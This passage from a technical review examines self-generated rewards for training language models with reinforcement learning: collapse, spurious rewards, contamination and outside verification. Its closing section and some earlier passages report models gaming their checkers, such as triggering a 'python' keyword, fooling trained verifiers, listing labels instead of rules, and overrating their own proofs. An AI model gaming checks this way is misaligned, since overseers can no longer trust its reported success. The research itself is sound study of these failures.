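Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random tilt, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. $F(a)$ is the push at the problems' initial confidence $a$, and $F^\star$ is the maximum push, about 0.096. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. Lower initial confidence also reduces it, because the tilt has more time to grow.

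In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, $F(a)$ is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.51, so the formula gives a critical number of about 510, compared with 536 in the simulations. This is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse, but that is a coincidence, because Ding chose $\lambda$ for the simulation rather than measuring it in a language model.

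The simulations also confirmed that batch size has little effect. Increasing it from 8 to 128 only about doubled the critical number. When the model started with more than 79% confidence on every problem, none of its answers changed in any of 288 runs, even when training lasted much longer.

Training on one problem may make the model more confident in the answers it already favours on other problems, for example when it learns a method that they share. In the theory, this effect, if strong enough, also prevents collapse at any dataset size.

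### The test on a small Transformer

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The model first learned from labelled examples until it was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version, and then trained on its own majority votes. The full test had 924 runs.

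The clearest evidence for the theory came from removing the shared push. In one version of the network, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the output, so no parameter could push every input toward the same answer. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding restored a strong shared push, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. An ordinary network also collapsed more often when it had a larger training set or started out less confident. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more.

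The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured each network's shared and protective effects before the unlabelled training and used them to simulate its chance of collapse. The simulation ranked the risks well, giving a run that collapsed a higher risk than one that did not about 87% of the time. But it predicted collapse in 46% of runs on average, while 71% collapsed. Its yes-or-no forecasts were right for 71% of the combinations of setting and dataset size, slightly below the 73% from always predicting collapse. In one confident network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the tilt, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

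The error arises partly because training changes how strongly problems affect one another, while the simulation keeps those effects fixed. A network can also shift many answers together in more than one way. Ding tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In all 24 runs with a bonus above the predicted strength, the network no longer gave one answer to everything. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that gave both answers about equally often.

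These experiments show that a shared push can cause this kind of collapse in a small network. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so we don't yet know whether the same mechanism explains the boundary that He and colleagues found.

### When an exploration bonus prevents collapse

Another approach is to reward variety within each problem. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, use "exploration" for any term in the reward or the loss that keeps the policy spread over several answers. They find that the policy always ends up favouring one answer if exploration is too weak, and always stays spread out if it is strong enough. In between, the result depends on where the policy starts.

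One form of exploration pulls the policy toward giving every answer equally often. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the reward is the chance that another rollout agrees. In this model, a pull with strength below 0.10 cannot prevent collapse, and one above 0.28 makes all ten answers equally likely, which is no better than guessing. Between these values, a weaker pull can stop a leading answer if it is applied early. The strength needed is about 0.18 when the answer has 20% of the probability and about 0.23 when it has 30%.

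A bonus for rare answers can preserve variety without making all answers equally likely. With $G$ rollouts per group, an answer that appears $n$ times gets a bonus of $-c\ln(n/G)$, where $c$ is the strength. Consider a nearly collapsed group of eight, in which seven rollouts give the majority answer and one gives another. Each majority rollout earns $1+0.13c$, and the exception earns $2.08c$. The exception comes out ahead if

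$$c>\frac{1}{\ln 7}\approx 0.51$$

For a group of $G$, the threshold is $1/\ln(G-1)$. This assumes that the bonus is part of the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the trainer adds it afterwards, the division has already enlarged the majority's lead from 1 to about 3.02, so the bonus has to be about three times as strong. A policy that is still spread over many answers needs somewhat less:

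| Rollouts per group | Bonus added before the division | Added after, policy still spread out | Added after, policy nearly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

These thresholds come from a model of one problem in which one answer leads and the others are equally likely. Hwang and Hwang tested them by running TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH500 problems, with eight rollouts per group. They chose the problems so that half of the initial majority answers were wrong. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer, depending on the random seed. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, at most 1.9% had collapsed. Adding the same bonus after the division made little difference, with 62% to 77% collapsing. The measured threshold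 was between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it, and each range contains the predicted value.

Such a bonus can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer overtake a wrong majority. The bonus depends only on how often an answer appears, so if two answers became equally likely, they would receive identical average updates and neither would pass the other. Correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that depends on more than frequency, such as a test of whether the answers are right. In real training, sampling noise and shared parameters can still change the order, but the bonus doesn't make those changes more likely to favor the correct answer.

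In the same experiment, preserving variety cost most of the gain in pass@1. The last column shows the accuracy when a separate model, trained to judge steps of reasoning, picked the best of 32 responses. All figures are percentages:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Best of 32, chosen by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4 | – | 60.3 |
| TTRL without the bonus | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| TTRL with a bonus of 0.6 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

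The bonus preserved many more correct answers among the samples, but nearly all of the improvement in single answers disappeared. When a judge chose among 32 responses to these problems, the untrained model did better than either trained version. However, the problem set was designed so that half of the initial majorities were wrong, and training might do better on a more typical set.

### Using collapse to choose a model

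He and colleagues also use collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the point in majority-vote training when reward accuracy falls below 1%. By then, almost every rollout is wrong but still earns a reward. The idea is that a model whose confidence tracks correctness should take longer to collapse and learn more from labelled rewards.

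Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those with a later collapse step generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of labelled training on DAPO. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much room a model has to improve. Pass@k is also misleading on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the right option.

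The test can take fairly little compute, because it is meant to make the model collapse quickly. Updating the weights after every problem, which ruins ordinary voting runs, made the models collapse sooner, between steps 14 and 195, and kept their ranking roughly the same. Testing all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the labelled training runs.

He and colleagues say that the test needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one the correct answer would have produced. Measuring the collapse step as they define it therefore requires labels, though a small labelled sample might be enough. The evidence is also limited to seven models and one 30-problem test. Three of the models collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, which are too close together to rank those models with much confidence. The measure may help rule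 out a poor starting model, but it has not yet been shown to distinguish between two similar ones.

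## What the early gains consist of

Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching a model anything new, but there are other possible explanations for the early gains. The model may also be learning how to present its answers, relying more on a habit that happens to work, or recalling test problems from pretraining, and several of these can happen at once. If a gain comes from formatting, a better prompt could produce the same gain without training, and if it comes from memory, it won't carry over to new problems.

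### Learning the answer format

The clearest case is the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a base model, and it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. These are its scores in percent before and after training on MATH:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 |
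| GRPO, correct answers | 74.7 | 56.0 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Intuitor | 71.1 | 53.0 | 9.9 | 29.6 | 31.0 |

The model is unlikely to have learned grade-school mathematics from scratch in a short training run without answers. Intuitor added just 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, the only test that didn't use the chat format. The lack of chat format may explain the small gain, but MMLU-Pro also covers many subjects besides mathematics, which may explain it too.

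Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores that seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, three of them on confidence rewards, reported for models before training. Many were well below the scores in Qwen's own releases or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training, while a standardized evaluation had found about 64%. With the higher starting score, a reported gain of 21 points shrinks to about 7.

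That comparison may be too harsh, because a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score. A fair test would score both versions the same way, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release those weights, along with the model's individual answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in a fixed layout, substantially lowered the starting accuracy of Qwen's base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought it up to the score it already had without the template.

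Format can't explain all of the early gains, though. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for putting an answer in the required box, it gained about half as much as it did from majority voting.

### "Spurious Rewards" and habits from pretraining

Shao and colleagues wanted to know how closely a reward has to track the right answer. They trained ten models with GRPO on the same mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and changed only the reward. After 300 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 had risen as follows:

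| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | It matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common answer among 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | It matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A virtual coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It contains any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority voting raised scores by only 5.7 points more than random rewards did. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers each added 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

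The results did not carry over to other model families. OLMo-2 improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers, and random or incorrect rewards either did not improve the Llama models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on all ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did not help the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain on MATH500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they measured a starting score of 48.6%, while Shao and colleagues measured 36.8%. Shao and colleagues also used TTRL's original settings without tuning them for each model.

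One reason for the difference is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Every kind of training made code reasoning more common at first, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6%. When training rewarded correct answers, code reasoning rose quickly and then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. On average, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

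The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also wrote code often, but its responses with code were less accurate than its responses without code (39.9% compared with 61.5%). Nearly all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped writing code. In both models, training shifted responses toward whichever method was already more accurate.

Changing the prompt can have much the same effect. Making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

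Code is also only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH500 and somewhat less well on harder tests. They suggest two reasons. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound, and a response has to contain a readable answer to match any label. These effects may also explain why He and colleagues saw accuracy improve when they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were wrong.

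### How a coin flip can train a model

Random rewards shouldn't favour any kind of response, because the advantages GRPO computes from them average zero. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. In their runs, the rule stopped reinforcing a token once its probability had risen 20% above its old value. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02. Random rewards can therefore keep raising the probability of common tokens but not rare ones, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

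In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to an update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. Clipping could still matter, because a small bias can add up over many updates while random changes tend to cancel out. But the gains without clipping are hard to reconcile with the original explanation.

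They propose that the strength of the model matters most. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model with extra training in long reasoning, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random rewards. (This run had no clipping and broke down around step 150, but a run with clipping also improved.) Their argument is that random rewards do less damage when most rollouts are right. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the reward that the correct ones lose, relative to the group's average, is on average

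$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if either two or 14 are. In each case, the loss equals the full amount that accurate rewards would have given the correct rollouts, so random rewards leave them with nothing on average. The formula can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why the model improves.

Two other experiments narrow down the possible causes. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave a policy two equally good options. A standard policy gradient behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever option the policy had preferred at the start. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on the same responses with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. That difference must come from the checkpoints rather than from luck in which responses were rewarded. *Checking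 the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, considers the cause an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### Test problems seen in pretraining

A model's training data can include the problems later used to test it, which researchers call contamination. To look for it, Wu and colleagues cut off the end of each test problem and asked models to continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and then answered it correctly. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

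| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete MATH500 problems, but to only 2.0% of the LiveMathBench ones. TTRL reported its largest gains on the same three tests that the model could complete.

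Wu and colleagues then generated problems that no model could have seen. Their RandomCalculation sets consist of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, built from random whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, it was

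$$r=1-0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 50 and the model answers 50.5, it earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.745.

The model improved steadily with this reward. Random rewards and wrong majority answers gave small, unstable gains at best, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. Reversing the correct signal quickly destroyed performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards help on MATH500 mainly by getting Qwen to retrieve memorized answers.

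The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve every skill, but it doesn't isolate memory as the cause, because long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing code may help a model organize a geometry problem but does little for a calculation it still has to do without running the code. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which it couldn't do by reciting stored answers. When they gave the problems a different story, it stopped using code. The model may therefore remember methods for familiar types of problem as well as particular answers.

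Newer models may have the same weakness. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Qwen3-8B improved substantially with incorrect rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. The paper attributes this to contamination, although Qwen3-8B showed weaker signs of memorization than Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Wu and colleagues did not test confidence rewards or ordinary majority voting on the new arithmetic problems. Their results are a reason to distrust gains on old tests, but they do not prove that self-generated rewards fail on new ones.

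### Reaching the same answers more often

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps distinguish sharpening from learning. Suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 10%. Training on its majority answers raises the first to 95% and lowers the second to zero:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 30% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@32 | 98% | 50% |

The model's single answers are now much better, but it solves only half as many problems as before when given 32 attempts (pass@32). It has concentrated on answers it could already reach and lost a correct answer that it gave less often. If it had learned to solve new problems, pass@32 would tend to rise on a harder set, where it had room to improve.

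Hwang and Hwang saw this trade-off when they compared TTRL with and without an exploration bonus, but they did not report pass@32 for the untrained model, so their runs don't show how much training reduced coverage. Lin and colleagues found that TTRL newly taught models to solve only 0.7% of problems, which also points to sharpening, despite the limits of their categories.

Pass@k can rise without a model learning any mathematics. A model that learns to box its answers can improve on both pass@1 and pass@k. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k, even on questions that aren't multiple choice, because many competition answers are small whole numbers.

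Training can go beyond sharpening when the reward contains outside information. On the new arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model, so training did more than teach it to pick the best of 16 answers it could already give. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never reached that level, even with correct rewards.

### Evidence of real transfer

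The best evidence that self-generated rewards improve reasoning is a gain on tasks unlike those in training. TTRL trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and improved its scores on others, but this is weak evidence because the model had probably seen AIME 2024, AMC and MATH500 in pretraining, and the same memories or habits could help on all three.

Intuitor's gains on code after training only on mathematics are harder to dismiss. In the run with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on LiveCodeBench kept rising after accuracy on MATH500 had levelled off. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval's general questions also rose from 3.7% to 7.1%, slightly above the 6.9% for GRPO with correct answers. Random rewards made training collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so not just any reward would have produced these gains.

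Some of the gain on code may still come from format. Zhao and colleagues tracked a model's answers to ten LiveCodeBench questions as it was trained with Intuitor on programming problems. The model first learned to produce valid code, and only later began to explain its reasoning before writing the program. Fewer invalid programs would raise the score even if the model understood programming no better. The larger models also had no advantage over GRPO on LiveCodeBench, which is another reason for caution.

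### Controls for a convincing experiment

An experiment that claims better reasoning from self-generated rewards needs controls for each of these explanations:

1. **A strong starting score.** Test the untrained model with several prompts, with and without a chat template, and with a few worked examples. Then score the trained model in the same way, with the same length limit.
2. **Uninformative rewards.** Repeat the training with random and format-only rewards. Only the improvement beyond these runs is evidence that confidence or agreement carried useful information.
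3. **Different model families.** Include at least one model from outside the Qwen family, preferably one with public training data, such as OLMo.
4. **New problems.** Use tests written after the model's training data was collected, or generate fresh ones. They should include problems that need reasoning as well as arithmetic, and a partial-prompt check can reveal whether the model has seen the older tests.
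5. **Pass@k before and after training.** Report it for several values of k, along with how many problems the model gained and lost. For problems with easily guessed answers, check the reasoning too.
6. **Transfer outside the training subject.** Count invalid or unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, so that a gain in format doesn't look like a gain in skill.
7. **Repeated runs with a stopping rule fixed in advance.** Random-reward runs can succeed or fail by chance, and choosing the best checkpoint by its test score requires labels.

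## Adding evidence from outside the model

Votes and confidence scores come from the model being trained, so training changes the reward along with the model. The result of checking a response with a calculator, compiler or answer key doesn't depend on how often the model gives that response, so these checks can keep rewarding a correct answer that the model rarely gives.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. They describe its usefulness with a single number:

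$$J=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct})-\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

On average, a correct response gets a higher advantage than a wrong one by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes correct responses more likely when $J$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. A checker that accepts 70% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.3, so the model still learns, but more slowly. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results, learning reversed at $J=0$, as predicted.

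Majority voting has a $J$ of 1 on a question when the majority is right and a negative $J$ when it is wrong. In the earlier group, four rollouts answered 12, three gave the correct answer of 15 and one answered 9. The vote accepted none of the three correct rollouts and four of the five wrong ones, so $J$ was −0.8. Even a mediocre outside check would do better on such a question, as long as the model sometimes gives the correct answer.

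### Tool-verified voting

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, added code execution to TTRL's majority vote. Their method, T³RL, works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question from the policy.
2. For each response, have a second model (the verifier) write a short Python program that recomputes the answer from the question. The verifier can use the response as a hint.
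3. Run the program. If the output matches the response's final answer, the response counts as verified.
4. Hold the vote, giving verified responses extra weight, such as five votes instead of one. The winner is the pseudo-label.
5. Train on 32 of the responses with GRPO, as in TTRL.

Suppose one of the responses that answered 15 in the group of eight above passes the check. The correct answer, 15, then wins seven votes to four. But if a response that answered 12 also passes, the wrong answer, 12, wins eight to seven.

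The extra votes changed the pseudo-label in 5.40% of cases on AIME 2024, 10.75% on AMC and 12.87% on MATH500. T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of three tests and five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly by 1 to 4 points. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistency is better evidence than any single result. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 rose the most, from 15.8% to 20.8%, which is one or two more problems out of 30.

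For the same model, the MATH500 results by difficulty were:

| Level | TTRL | T³RL | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95.0 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 47.0 | 49.0 | 2.0 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that harder problems benefit more. That is true of the relative gains, but the gain in points is about the same at the three hardest levels.

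The verifier in these runs was a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. It passed only 51.5% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's correct responses, and its published accuracy and precision imply that it also passed more than a fifth of the wrong ones, so its $J$ was only about 0.3. This explains why T³RL still counts unverified responses and why ignoring them worked less well.

Running code accounted for half of the gain on AIME. The score rose to 18.3% when the verifier only read and judged the responses, and execution added the other 2.5 points. Liao and colleagues also had the policy write the programs that checked its own responses. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then reached only 16.7%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all of their gains.

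Running a program ensures that the arithmetic is right, but the program may still calculate the wrong thing. If the verifier misreads the question in the same way as the policy, the output confirms the mistake. With a weak verifier of 0.5 billion parameters, the programs often just printed the answer they were supposed to check, and T³RL averaged 14.3%, below TTRL's 15.7%.

On Knights and Knaves puzzles with two characters, the verifier instead wrote logical constraints for Z3, a program that solves them. T³RL raised a small Qwen model from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%. In the published example, the constraints restate the puzzle and Z3 solves it, so the policy was learning from a reliable solver, which most tasks don't have.

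### When a model checks its own answers

In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5. Finding an expression takes trial and error, but a single calculation is enough to check it.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these problems. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression was correct, and this verdict became the reward. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards dipped, which they attribute to the policy trying to exploit the verifier. The share then recovered and settled above 50%, and the model's true success rate rose throughout.

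Both models did better with this reward than with trajectory-level entropy. But trajectory-level entropy is a weak baseline, since it had made Qwen3-1.7B-Base fill its responses with repetition in another experiment. The comparison also left out majority voting. Results depended on the wording of the verification prompt too. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just above 60% to more than 80%.

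He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward because it exploits the generation-verification gap. They argue that external checks stay equally reliable as the model improves. This is true of a program that evaluates a Countdown expression, but in self-verification the same weights produce both the answer and the check, so the check changes when the weights change. Self-verification is better understood as a way to use knowledge that the model has but did not apply when it wrote the answer. On Countdown that knowledge is basic arithmetic, which even a small model has mostly learned. A model that has learned a false rule is likely to apply it again when it checks its work.

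### Programs as a source of correct answers

*Absolute Zero* trains one model both to write programming tasks and to solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The model then has to work out one missing part:

- **The output.** Python compares the model's answer with the real output.
- **An input.** Python runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any that gives the right output.
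- **The program.** The model sees half of the example inputs and outputs, and Python tests its program on the hidden examples too.

The reward for writing a task is 1 minus the model's success rate at solving it, or 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails. A task the model solves in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. Python calculates the answers, so harder problems don't make the labels less reliable, as they do in R-Zero.

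Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests. Larger versions of the model gained more overall. The 3-billion-parameter version improved by 5.7 points and the 14-billion one by 13.2. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points. Some of the Qwen models' gain on mathematics may come from learning the answer format.

The method works only for programs that always give the same output for the same input, so it runs each program twice to check this. Running the code in Python also doesn't check how the model reached its answer. The Llama model occasionally produced chains of thought that *Absolute Zero* describes as concerning, but it would still have earned the reward if its output was correct.

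### Formal proofs and trained proof graders

Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof by fixed rules, so training a model can't make Lean accept an invalid step. But a person or model must first translate the problem into Lean. If a faulty translation assumes that a number is both greater than 1 and less than 0, any conclusion follows from that contradiction, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that doesn't establish anything about the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of five formal benchmarks. The audit reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

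In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians provided the outside evidence by scoring a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader listed the faults it found and gave a score, and it received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

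A grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but reporting faults that don't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used expert ratings of the grader's comments to train a second grader that checks whether the reported faults are real. Including the second grader's verdict in the reward raised the average quality score of the comments from 0.85 to 0.96. The second grader also produced those scores, so they are not an independent measure.

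The model that writes the proofs had a similar problem. When it assessed its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find errors. Its reward therefore covers both the proof and the self-assessment:

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

$R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the model's score for its own proof matches the grader's and its comments are sound. If a proof is worth 0.5, the total reward is 0.62 when the model assesses it accurately and at most 0.50 when the model claims it is perfect. If the proof is worthless, the totals are 0.24 and 0 respectively.

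In the last two rounds of training, the system also replaced the experts in labelling proofs. It graded each new proof many times and checked the reported faults. If enough gradings with confirmed faults agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no fault was confirmed, it received a 1. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every grading misses the error in a false proof, the proof gets full marks, just as a mistake that most rollouts share wins a majority vote.

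The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts, not the trained grader, marked these proofs. The results depended on a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem and graded each one 64 times.

### A small labelled set combined with confidence

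Outside evidence can also come from a few worked solutions. Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, combined 100 verified reasoning traces on cybersecurity with 3,000 unlabelled questions. Their method, HyTuning, trains the model to imitate the traces and applies Intuitor's self-certainty reward to the questions.

On questions with a trace, HyTuning combines the two methods. It decides how much to trust self-certainty by measuring whether each step of the model's reasoning makes its final answer more likely:

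$$\text{PRG}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;\ln p_t-\ln p_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the model's final answer after step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.4, stays at 0.4 and then rises to 0.8, PRG is (0.69 + 0 + 0.69)/3 = 0.46. When PRG is low, the update relies more on imitation. PRG measures support for whatever answer the model gives, so it is another internal signal, and the outside information comes from the traces.

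The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU:

| Training | Data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.8 |
| Imitation | 100 traces | 47.8 |
| Intuitor | 3,000 unlabelled questions | 49.4 |
| HyTuning | Both | 54.1 |
| GRPO | Full labelled set | 57.0 |

HyTuning came within 3 points of GRPO with about 3% of the labelled data. It had more data than either method it combines, but the extra data doesn't explain the whole gain, since weighting the two methods equally worked less well than leaving imitation out. After training with 100 traces and 3,000 unlabelled questions from finance, HyTuning averaged 42.7% on two finance tests, compared with 34.4% for Intuitor.

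The traces also made high confidence more trustworthy, though not fully reliable. On a 500-question cybersecurity test, 4 of HyTuning's 25 most confident answers were wrong, so Ma and colleagues recommend keeping human review. It is also unclear how far the labelled set could shrink. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has established how much outside evidence self-training needs to avoid degrading.

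### Incomplete tests and exploited checkers

A software test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an attacker model allowed repeated attempts found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. Other checks reject correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 mathematics responses that automatic checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct, often with the answer in an unexpected format or notation.

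Such errors don't always harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained with weak software tests and found that close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to real bugs, but accuracy on separate problems stayed within a small margin set in advance. The tests still accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, so $J$ was well above zero.

A checker's errors are more dangerous when the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final MATH500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, on arithmetic tasks, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

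Trained checkers can have such triggers even if nobody planted them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify mathematics answers. The model did well on a fixed set of responses, but the policy learned to fool it during reinforcement learning, and training eventually collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable. In another case from *Checking the Checkers*, a model judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

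Even a checker that follows fixed rules can reward the wrong behaviour. On one logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule that explained how a set of examples was labelled, but the checker tested only whether the submitted program gave each example the right label. Models trained with checkable rewards learned to pass by listing the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

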